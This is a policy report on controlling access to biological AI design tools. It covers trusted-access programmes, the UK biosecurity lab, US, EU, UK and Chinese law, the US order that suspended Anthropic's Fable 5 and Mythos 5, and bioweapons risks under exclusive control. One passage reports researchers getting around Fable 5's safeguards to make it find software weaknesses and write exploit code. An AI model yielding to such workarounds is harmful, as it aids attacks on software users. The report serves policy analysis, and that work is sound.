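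OpenAI announced a separate access route for selected agencies of the US government and its allies that work on public health or biodefence. These agencies must limit use to defined tasks and authorised users, protect their data and have experts review the model's scientific output. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw access. Its plan also rules out using the model to design, carry out or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research as the US government defines it (broadly, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful).

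The first partners have different uses for GPT-Rosalind. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, combines AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design and assess countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen enzymes for treatments and to study emerging biological threats, though outsiders may struggle to tell whether research on threats is purely defensive. The Decoder reports that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA are using the model for DNA screening.

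CEPI, the vaccine coalition, is also a partner, and it had an urgent use for the model at launch. The Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which had no licensed vaccine, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and the WHO had declared an international emergency on 17 May. An outbreak like this is a good test of trusted access, because the value of finding vaccine candidates faster depends on whether a vaccine reaches people in time.

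The general rules for GPT-Rosalind could hinder some defensive products. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* restricts the model to internal work by authorised staff and forbids customers from building it into services for outside users. This suits a vaccine laboratory better than a company that wants to run a warning service for hundreds of hospitals. The company could use the model to develop its service, but it couldn't run the model in the finished product unless OpenAI made an exception for biodefence teams.

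OpenAI has a separate programme that gives vetted organisations its ordinary models for biology, with terms that deal more directly with insiders. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have a way for staff to report misconduct, review who has access, name a person to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI may suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services or business. That power is useful when someone steals an account, but a public health agency that relied on a model under these terms would need another tool ready in case OpenAI cut it off during an outbreak.

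### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The lab's first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

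OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models and technical support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of this is cash. Credits can pay for a lot of computer analysis, but not for technicians, laboratory materials or clinical trials. The lab will have to pay for those with the public £100 million or money from other donors, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic funding.

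The British government has also set aside £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026). This money could matter as much as the credits if laboratory work turns out to be the slower part.

The lab will work with government agencies that cover human health, animal health and defence science. It will also help Britain's medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and decide how to regulate drugs designed by AI. Its work with the regulator may be among its more valuable jobs, because if the regulator decides in advance what evidence it wants for an AI-designed treatment, developers can collect it from the start and may avoid repeating tests during an outbreak.

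Google DeepMind has agreed to join research projects and will look into giving the lab access to its models, a less definite promise than the other two companies made. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its own biological AI models and expertise, so the lab will have more than one supplier, including a domestic one.

The government's announcement didn't name a director, a site or a start date, and Stan notes that it also didn't say how many years the £100 million would cover. The lab would get £50 million a year if the money covered two years, but only £10 million a year if it covered ten. It is therefore too early to judge how much laboratory work the lab can support.

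### CEPI's shared platform

CEPI wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 343 days, and only three of them went on the final design, so nearly all the time saved has to come from other steps. For example, CEPI could prepare candidates for whole families of viruses before an outbreak, and arrange trials and factories in advance.

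Its planned AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, is meant to help with many of these steps. Carter and Olsen describe a system of AI agents that would bring together data and tools for tracking diseases, designing vaccines and preparing regulatory applications. Its users would include researchers, health officials, vaccine manufacturers, and people who supply data or tools.

CEPI will match its checks to the risk of each dataset or tool, much as NTI proposes. The same arrangement will protect patients' records, human genomes and companies' confidential data. These would have needed access controls anyway, so adding biosecurity may cost fairly little extra.

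Carter and Olsen also describe protections besides user checks. Data owners would keep their data instead of sending it to a central store. CEPI would assess the risks of each model it adds, and an AI agent might monitor the whole system and flag problems. Automatic monitoring makes sense because so many users and tools would be hard to watch by hand, but CEPI will need to test how often the monitor misses misuse and how often it interrupts legitimate work. RAND is helping identify ways people might misuse the platform.

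CEPI is designing these protections before it builds most of the system, which is easier than adding them later but means nobody can yet say how well they work. Carter and Olsen write that technical development is only beginning.

### What allies add

Several countries can try more approaches than one country can. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of finding a good vaccine candidate. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. But if all five start from the same model's shortlist, they are likely to share its mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Allied programmes would therefore gain more by dividing up the approaches and using different models than by giving every laboratory access to the same model.

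The same applies when one laboratory checks another's results. A British team that asks GPT-Rosalind to review an American team's GPT-Rosalind analysis hasn't checked it very independently. The British team would do better to repeat the key experiment with its own materials and staff. A government about to buy millions of doses has good reason to pay for that repeat experiment first.

Allies can also protect one another against a loss of access. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Disables Advanced Models Over U.S. Export Controls*. A company can also decide to withhold access itself, as Anthropic did in September when it declined to let AISI, Britain's AI testing body, try Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest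 Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A month later Anthropic promised the new British lab access to its models.

Most of the AI that the British lab expects to use comes from American-owned companies, so having several suppliers wouldn't help much if the US government restricted them all. The lab would be safer if it held the weights of at least one capable model. It could use an open-weight model, though that might be weaker, or ask a developer for a copy of a restricted one, though that would add to the risk of theft. It could also keep things that would stay useful without continued access, such as tested vaccine candidates, detection software and trained staff.

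A trusted-access programme limited to close American and British allies could exclude the people best placed to test its products or warn others of an outbreak. A trial of whether an Ebola vaccine prevents infection has to take place where people are at risk of catching Ebola, and local health workers are often the first to see an unusual illness.

### Measured results

When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, its strongest published laboratory result was in ordinary biotechnology. Buntz reports that in February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to direct an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%. People prepared the samples, and the model had laboratory robots and scientific papers to work with, so the figure measures the whole system and doesn't show how much the model contributed.

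GPT-Rosalind has also sped up data analysis. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) describes a project in which nearly 2,000 copies of the model, working as agents, analysed the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes in mouse brains. They processed data from about 7.7 million cells in 32 minutes. Scientists still have to test the proposed explanations in the laboratory, which will take far longer. If most of the explanations are wrong, the laboratory could even lose time testing them.

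Neither project produced a defence against a disease. OpenAI's launch announcement for Rosalind Biodefense describes what partners plan to do, and OpenAI promises in its June plan to measure the effects. The British lab and CEPI's platform are at an even earlier stage. The case for these programmes therefore rests on general evidence that AI speeds up parts of research, and on the argument that defenders should benefit first.

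OpenAI says it wants to distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress, and to test its tools in preparedness exercises. In a useful exercise, organisers could give two similar public health teams the same simulated outbreak, let only one team use the model, and compare how soon each recognised the threat and how many false alarms it raised. This would produce evidence without waiting for a real pandemic, though the organisers would learn little about manufacturing or public trust.

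### Keeping results secret

Defensive research often produces information that people have good reason to keep private. A study of a country's weak points could help an attacker, and a company may want to patent a treatment. But other laboratories can't check results they never see, and may waste months on a candidate treatment that has already failed elsewhere.

OpenAI asks teams in its developer programme to distribute their work as widely as possible, but for government users it puts more stress on data protection. It promises to publish its own general findings if they don't create new dangers. The British government didn't explain in its announcement which of the new lab's results would become public.

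One compromise would be to share defences while restricting access to the threat research behind them. Manufacturers can usually make and test a vaccine without reading a secret assessment of how someone might attack. Vetted laboratories in allied countries could check the threat research, and funders could require teams to report failed candidates as well as successful ones. Companies may resist reporting failures because it can hurt their share price, but keeping failures private slows everyone else's research.

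### Vetting and poorer countries

Rosalind Biodefense is open to applicants everywhere, but its vetting will probably favour established institutions in rich countries, as other access checks do. A small laboratory in Uganda may have no lawyer or security officer, even if its scientists know more about a local outbreak than scientists at those institutions do.

American laboratories have other advantages. In *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* (October 2026), OpenAI announced sponsored access that only laboratories at US universities can apply for. OpenAI also offers two levels of access to GPT-Rosalind. Organisations approved for the lower level get an older model under stricter monitoring and need a further review before they can use the newer one. An organisation with little experience of such reviews could gain OpenAI's approval and still end up with the weaker tool.

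Rejected applicants to Rosalind Biodefense don't get detailed feedback, because OpenAI receives so many proposals. They may reapply, but a laboratory can't easily fix the problem without knowing whether it was the science or the security. OpenAI could at least tell applicants which part of the review they failed. CEPI could also help promising laboratories meet the requirements before an emergency, perhaps by paying for a shared security officer in each region.

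### More research and more accidents

If these programmes succeed, more people will do more biological research, and some will have accidents. GovAI points out that laboratory accidents have long accompanied both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. Accidents are more common than deliberate misuse but usually less serious. AI could increase the number of accidents by speeding up experiments and drawing in laboratories with little safety experience.

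The total number of accidents can rise even as laboratories become safer. If AI triples the number of risky experiments and better safety halves the chance of an accident in each, there will still be 50% more accidents. The effect of AI on accidents is unknown, but many defensive projects would add almost none, because work such as improving air filters or modelling an outbreak on a computer doesn't require handling a live virus. Access programmes could favour such projects when they offer about as much protection as riskier ones.

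GovAI wants developers to require proof that a laboratory works safely before giving it access to the most capable models. This would address a risk that identity checks miss, since an honest scientist can still run a careless laboratory. Donors who already pay for AI credits could also fund safety training and equipment to help poorer laboratories meet the standard, which would protect staff even if the AI did not prove useful.

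GovAI also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses that involve AI. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a worker noticing a faulty seal before opening a container. Laboratories will report more near misses if they don't expect to lose access for doing so. For automated laboratories, GovAI wants standards for physical containment and rules on when a machine must stop an experiment so that a person can review it. A laboratory that runs experiments overnight would then need someone on call, and the pauses would reduce some of the speed gained from automation.

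## What governments can require or forbid

The access schemes described so far depend on developers agreeing to run them. Governments can sometimes compel developers to act, but legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for other purposes, such as controlling exports or funding research. As a result, the US government was able to shut down a leading chatbot worldwide in one evening, yet no federal law requires the maker of a biological design tool to test it or check its users. The Biological Weapons Convention also sets no rules on who may use a design tool, although it forbids the weapons themselves.

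### Bills and state laws in the United States

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of AI bills since 2019, but few have become law. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found in August 2026 that none of those laws imposed safety requirements on AI models, and that no federal agency had clear authority to write any. Five of the pending bills come closest to addressing access.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on access to design tools |
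|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Make DNA manufacturers screen orders and customers | None directly, since it controls a later step |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Have the Department of Energy evaluate the most advanced AI models before deployment | Probably little, because it is aimed at frontier models |
| Cloud LAB Act | Support remotely operated laboratories, with identity checks and records of experiments | Checks users of the laboratory, not of the tool |
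| Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act | Require a national strategy against the misuse of AI | None until someone acts on the strategy |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Allow sanctions and visa restrictions against foreigners who steal AI models | Helps protect weights that a developer keeps private |

By August, no committee had started amending any of the five bills. The first has unusually broad support. In June 2026, a coalition of life scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers asked Congress to make DNA screening mandatory, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation. But Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wrote in October that the Senate bill had not advanced since January.

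A 2024 bill went further than any of these. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological and other dangers and, if necessary, prohibit the models' deployment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

For now, most of the binding safety rules on American AI developers come from the states. California's September 2025 law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 for developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. The New York law also requires safeguards against unreasonable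 risks.

Neither state regulates who may use a model, and a university laboratory that makes design tools falls far below both sets of thresholds. The laws also may not last. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on new state AI laws from a budget bill, but the White House has since set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them with a single national standard. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that its proposal contained no safeguards against biological risks.

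### Funding conditions and White House measures

Presidents can act without Congress by attaching conditions to federal money. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to fund life science research only if the researchers bought DNA from manufacturers that screened orders and customers. President Trump's May 2025 order on the safety of biological research called for a revised policy within 90 days. No revised policy had appeared by August 2026, a year after the deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which draws on reporting by *The Washington Post*.

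The same article describes a shortage of staff for this work. About 30 White House officials worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked on the subject full time. The administration has since reopened its pandemic office, and a White House official said it was working to strengthen a Biden-era policy that had been too limited.

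Funding conditions apply only to people who accept the money. The 2024 policy didn't cover private companies, and the May 2025 order called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, which the White House hadn't published when Sherwood-Randall and colleagues wrote. This gap may matter less for design tools than for DNA orders, because so many of the tools come from universities. A funding agency could require grant holders to assess a tool's risk before releasing it, and to host it if the risk were high. That would cover many small developers that the state laws miss, though not foreign laboratories or companies with their own money.

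The government is also a large customer. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that agencies could reserve contracts, cloud credits and research partnerships for companies that meet basic biosecurity standards, which would need no new law. A company that adopts safeguards now bears a cost that less careful competitors avoid, and government contracts could offset it.

A more forceful option is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to use it to survey what frontier models can do in biology and how well their developers guard them. If a company had refused to adopt a known and workable safeguard, the government could then order it to do so. This could work for a hosted model, but the company couldn't add the safeguard to copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

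The administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but only for cybersecurity risks. In October, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which does mention biosecurity and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) points out that the companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

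### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have applied this power to the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect, but kept controls on exports of some DNA synthesis tools and software.

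Export law applies more readily to an AI model's weights than to its other parts, because anyone who obtains the weights has the technology itself. But the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Most biological design tools are free to download, so export controls can do little to restrict them. The controls are more relevant to the few tools whose developers have kept the weights private.

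Export controls can also apply inside the United States. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A laboratory with controlled weights might therefore need a licence before a visiting British researcher could work with them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a control at an AI company could shut out some of the staff needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

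### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same general-purpose model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of trusted partners for work on cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the date as 12 June, so the 10 June that FoxxeLabs gave for the shutdown is wrong.)

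The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By midnight it had switched off both models for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first American export control aimed at specific AI models.

The reported concern was cybersecurity, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses. It later tested eight other models, including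 some much weaker ones, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but its conclusion is easy to check because most of those models were on sale to the public. The government never published a detailed case of its own. Anthropic received only spoken evidence at first, and the letter gave no specifics.

Commerce began to relax the order on 26 June by allowing more than a hundred companies and some government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless programming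 requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing, and quick warnings about serious misuse.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence. Such letters don't require public consultation, and the department had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. *Harvard Law Review* notes that this is an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national.

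The larger legal problem is that someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not the model. The Commerce Department has generally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could argue that a rival might ask a model enough questions to train an imitation on the answers, as American companies accuse some Chinese laboratories of doing. That argument would probably not be enough, according to *Harvard Law Review*, because the rules don't count a mere possibility of obtaining technology as a transfer of it. In January the House of Representatives, apparently also seeing a gap, passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

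The legal argument could be easier for a dangerous biological tool. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the US Commerce Department can privately require a licence for any activity that it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department would still have to make that finding, but it wouldn't have to rely on a broad reading of a rule about military intelligence.

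R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because officials track goods through serial numbers and inspections. This is a good argument against controlling weights that people can copy, but a weaker one for hosted models, which their owner can turn off. Anthropic did so within hours, so the order was easy to enforce, but it was hard to confine to its intended targets. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned companies that foreign staff might also reach the models indirectly, through office software or automated agents. A university laboratory with researchers from a dozen countries would have had the same problem.

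### One government's power over its allies

The order applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries such as Britain, and nothing suggests that any allied government had a say in it. For the last four days of June, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 again while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its partners abroad.

Americans lost access on 12 June only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. If it had known every user's nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners. Managed access requires developers to learn much more about their users, which makes it easier to stop a malicious customer and also easier for a government to exclude customers by country.

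The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. An interruption of that length would still be a serious loss to a vaccine team trying to meet CEPI's 100-day target if its work depended on one of the unavailable models. The US government also had a reason to settle quickly. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

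The US government can sometimes limit access to an AI model without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although Congress has never set up an approval process for AI models.

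Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress has written into law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Such a law would be an improvement for allies if it required the government to give reasons and consider narrower measures first, though they still wouldn't have a vote in the decision.

### The European Union

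The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must produce technical documentation, give instructions to companies that build on the model, and meet transparency and copyright rules. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for misuse, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a level the leading chatbots have passed.

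Biological misuse is one of the risks these providers have to address. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and the European Commission also uses it to judge companies that comply in some other way. But companies still have a lot of freedom in how they test. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies' results are hard to compare because their methods and starting points differ. The EU's AI Office also sees little of how companies respond when a test or a user's behaviour worries them.

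GovAI also complains that companies mostly evaluate the version of a model that the public will use, and assess trusted access less consistently. This is directly relevant to programmes like Rosalind Biodefense. If vetted users get a model that refuses fewer questions, tests of the public version won't show what those users can do with it. GovAI wants companies to assess trusted access separately and report uplift in a standard format.

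Specialised biological tools seem mostly to fall outside these rules. The act has no category for them, so their treatment depends largely on how people use them. A tool built into a medical device may count as "high-risk" and face strict requirements, while the same tool in a research laboratory may face none. The act also exempts some scientific research and development. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think regulators could stretch the definition of a general-purpose model to include one that performs many different biological tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make this harder. Under their rough test, a general-purpose model is one that was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. A model that generates only proteins would not meet the second condition, however large it was.

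The EU Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would partly fill the gap. It would require suppliers of risky DNA to check that customers have a legitimate need, and create an advisory group to monitor biological AI models. If the group suspected that a model posed "biological systemic risk", it could alert EU institutions and refer the case to the bodies that enforce the AI Act. But it isn't clear what those bodies could order a developer to do if its tool fell outside the AI Act.

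### Britain and China

Britain has relied on existing regulators to control how people use AI, and has not regulated the development of advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised to legislate but still hasn't. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) noted the delay and proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI, along with defences against the risks from biological design tools. Without a law, AISI needs companies' consent to test their models before release, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it.

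China has binding rules on both AI and biology, but neither set deals specifically with biological design tools. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the Chinese public and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and allows only organisations established in China to do the riskier kinds. A Chinese laboratory that trains a design tool for its own use is therefore more likely to fall under the Biosecurity Law than under the AI measures. China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023, but it doesn't bind either country to control access to design tools.

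### Why computing thresholds miss biological tools

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a company can count operations before it finishes training, and small developers know at once that they are exempt. The thresholds also make some sense for chatbots, whose general ability has tended to grow with computing, but they work badly for biological design tools, which are much smaller.

EvolutionaryScale used just over 10^24 operations to train the largest version of ESM3, about a hundredth of California's threshold. A popular protein-folding tool that costs $10,000 to train is even further below the threshold.

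Biden's 2023 order on AI set a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers above it would have had to report to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A different number wouldn't have fixed the threshold's weakness, because what a design tool can do depends heavily on its training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure. The threshold would have covered the largest ESM3 model, whose makers say they took care over its risks, and also a huge model trained on crop genomes. It would have missed a small model trained on a rare set of measurements from a dangerous virus, though that model could well be the most worrying of the three.

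Thresholds also go out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. New York's law addresses one version of this problem by covering some models trained on the output of a larger one, but only if the new model cost more than $5 million. Most biological tools cost far less than that.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend federal rules based on both computing and biological capability. For design tools, the rules would have to rely mainly on capability. A regulator could still use computing as an easy first filter to find large models that deserve a closer look, as long as nobody treated low computing use as proof of safety.

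### Agreeing on triggers in advance

*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in December, proposes basing the rules directly on capability. It identifies hazardous things that biological tools might become able to do, sets a threshold for each, and links each threshold to policy responses that follow if a tool reaches it. Some of the responses are preparations that governments can make beforehand. According to the report, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in this way, and current rules can't respond to a new danger in near real time.

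For example, officials and scientists might agree in advance on a laboratory-validated test of one worrying ability and on what would happen if a tool passed it. Developers could publish freely until a tool did. After that, federal funders would require hosted access for tools of that kind, and the Commerce Department would consider controls on their weights.

The same method can prevent overreaction. In 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to look for sustained spread between people. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, found no unusual rise, and advised waiting.

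No such agreement existed for Fable 5. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging methods of getting around a model's safeguards. One of its four criteria is how much more a method lets a user do than tools that are already available. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would have scored very low on that criterion. If the scale had existed, the government might still have disagreed, but both sides would have been arguing about a defined question.

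Biology needs clearly defined thresholds at least as badly. Panjabi reports that Bill Gates said in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. A month earlier, Steph Guerra of RAND had told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. The two may agree on the facts but have different thresholds in mind. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop whose participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable signs, and strongly supported "if-then" rules.

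Choosing the signs is difficult. One of Panjabi's triggers is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. His matching response is to have independent evaluators test models before release, but people might not learn that the trigger had been reached without those tests, so the tests have to come first. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* similarly argues for building the means of assessment now, so that officials can tell slight help from dangerous uplift before a new release forces them to decide under pressure.

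The timing of restrictions is harder to get right for design tools than for chatbots. A test that finds a dangerous ability after a university has published the weights comes too late to restrict that tool. If others can copy a restricted tool within six months, a response that takes nine months to organise has to begin before the tool exists. The thresholds would therefore need to be based on early signs, such as a new kind of dataset or a less capable tool that is improving quickly. Early signs produce more false alarms, and each one could restrict useful research needlessly. It would help to make the first responses mild and easy to reverse, such as a short delay for testing, and to save export controls for stronger evidence.

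An "if-then" rule also depends on somebody carrying out the agreed response. Trump's order of May 2025 had a clear instruction and a 90-day deadline, and the administration missed the deadline by at least a year. Such a rule would be more dependable if Congress put the response into law, named the agency responsible, and specified what would happen if the agency did nothing.

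## Whether exclusive control could give one government an offensive capability

Restricting access to a biological design tool leaves it with fewer holders, and one of them could be a government that wants a weapon. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two leading models. If the US or another government did the same with a powerful biological design tool but kept using the tool itself, a restriction meant to prevent biological weapons might help that government develop one.

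This worry depends on five claims:

1. One government gets a tool that its rivals lack, or gets it much earlier.
2. The tool lets the government's scientists do something they otherwise couldn't.
3. The government can pass off the weapons work as defence.
4. Rivals can't prepare their own defences in time.
5. The government would use the weapon, or threaten to.

If each claim had a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a government could fail at any of these points. Even if the government with the tool never builds anything, exclusive control could set off an arms race, because a rival that suspects a secret programme may start its own.

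### How long one government could keep a lead

Most biological design tools would be hard to monopolise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that they come from 76 countries, and that 82.5% of the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index had at least one open-source component. The analysts found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easy it was to obtain. Another survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Google DeepMind limits its protein design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but that gives control to a company rather than a government.

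To gain an offensive capability from exclusive control, a government would need an unreleased tool or one trained on data that nobody else had. A lead of a few months, like AlphaFold 3's, probably wouldn't be enough, because a weapons programme takes years. The designs would still be useful after the lead ended, but by then rivals could use similar tools to study the same danger. A lead based on secret measurements could last longer, so an offensive capability is most plausible where controls on data and tools favour the same country.

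### What a tool would add to a large programme

States already have skilled scientists, so a design tool may give them a smaller relative improvement than it gives an amateur. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. Suppose a tool raises an amateur's chance of completing a difficult project from 1% to 2%, and a national laboratory's from 50% to 60%. The amateur's chance doubles, but that is a gain of one percentage point, compared with ten for the laboratory.

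An offensive capability also requires production, delivery and protection for the attacker's own side, which a design tool does not supply. The Soviet programme is the best historical test of how much these matter. It was by far the largest ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It began in 1928, and Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

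CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a secret Soviet programme at Biopreparat, code-named Ferment, to engineer strains that had never existed in nature. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Yet its stockpile still consisted of older strains that hadn't been genetically modified, and its delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for the widely reported biological warhead on an intercontinental missile.

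How much a better design tool would have helped the Soviet programme depends on what caused the gap between its research and its stockpile. The tool would have helped little if testing and production slowed the programme down, but it might have helped a great deal if the scientists struggled to design strains that worked as intended. In either case, the Soviet Union needed a huge organisation to get as far as it did, and a government without one couldn't use software as a substitute.

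The countries with the strongest AI are mostly not the ones that other governments most suspect of wanting biological weapons. The US State Department believes that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), but North Korea isn't a leader in AI. The United States is a leader in AI, but it renounced biological weapons in 1969. China is harder to place, because the State Department also accused its military of continuing biological research with possible military uses, and of using AI in that research, the Washington Times (2025) reports. These are one government's accusations against its rivals, and Russia has made similar accusations against the United States.

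### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and now has 189 parties. Article I forbids them to develop, produce or keep any biological agent or toxin "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The treaty uses this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of banned agents. As CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the criterion reaches far beyond finished weapons and covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so new technology doesn't make the treaty obsolete.

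The disadvantage is that an observer has to judge what a government intends. A ministry could use the same design tool legally to develop a vaccine and illegally to develop a weapon. It is also unclear whether the treaty bans research. Leitenberg writes that Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. If a government had only produced designs on a computer, lawyers could argue about whether it had moved from research to development.

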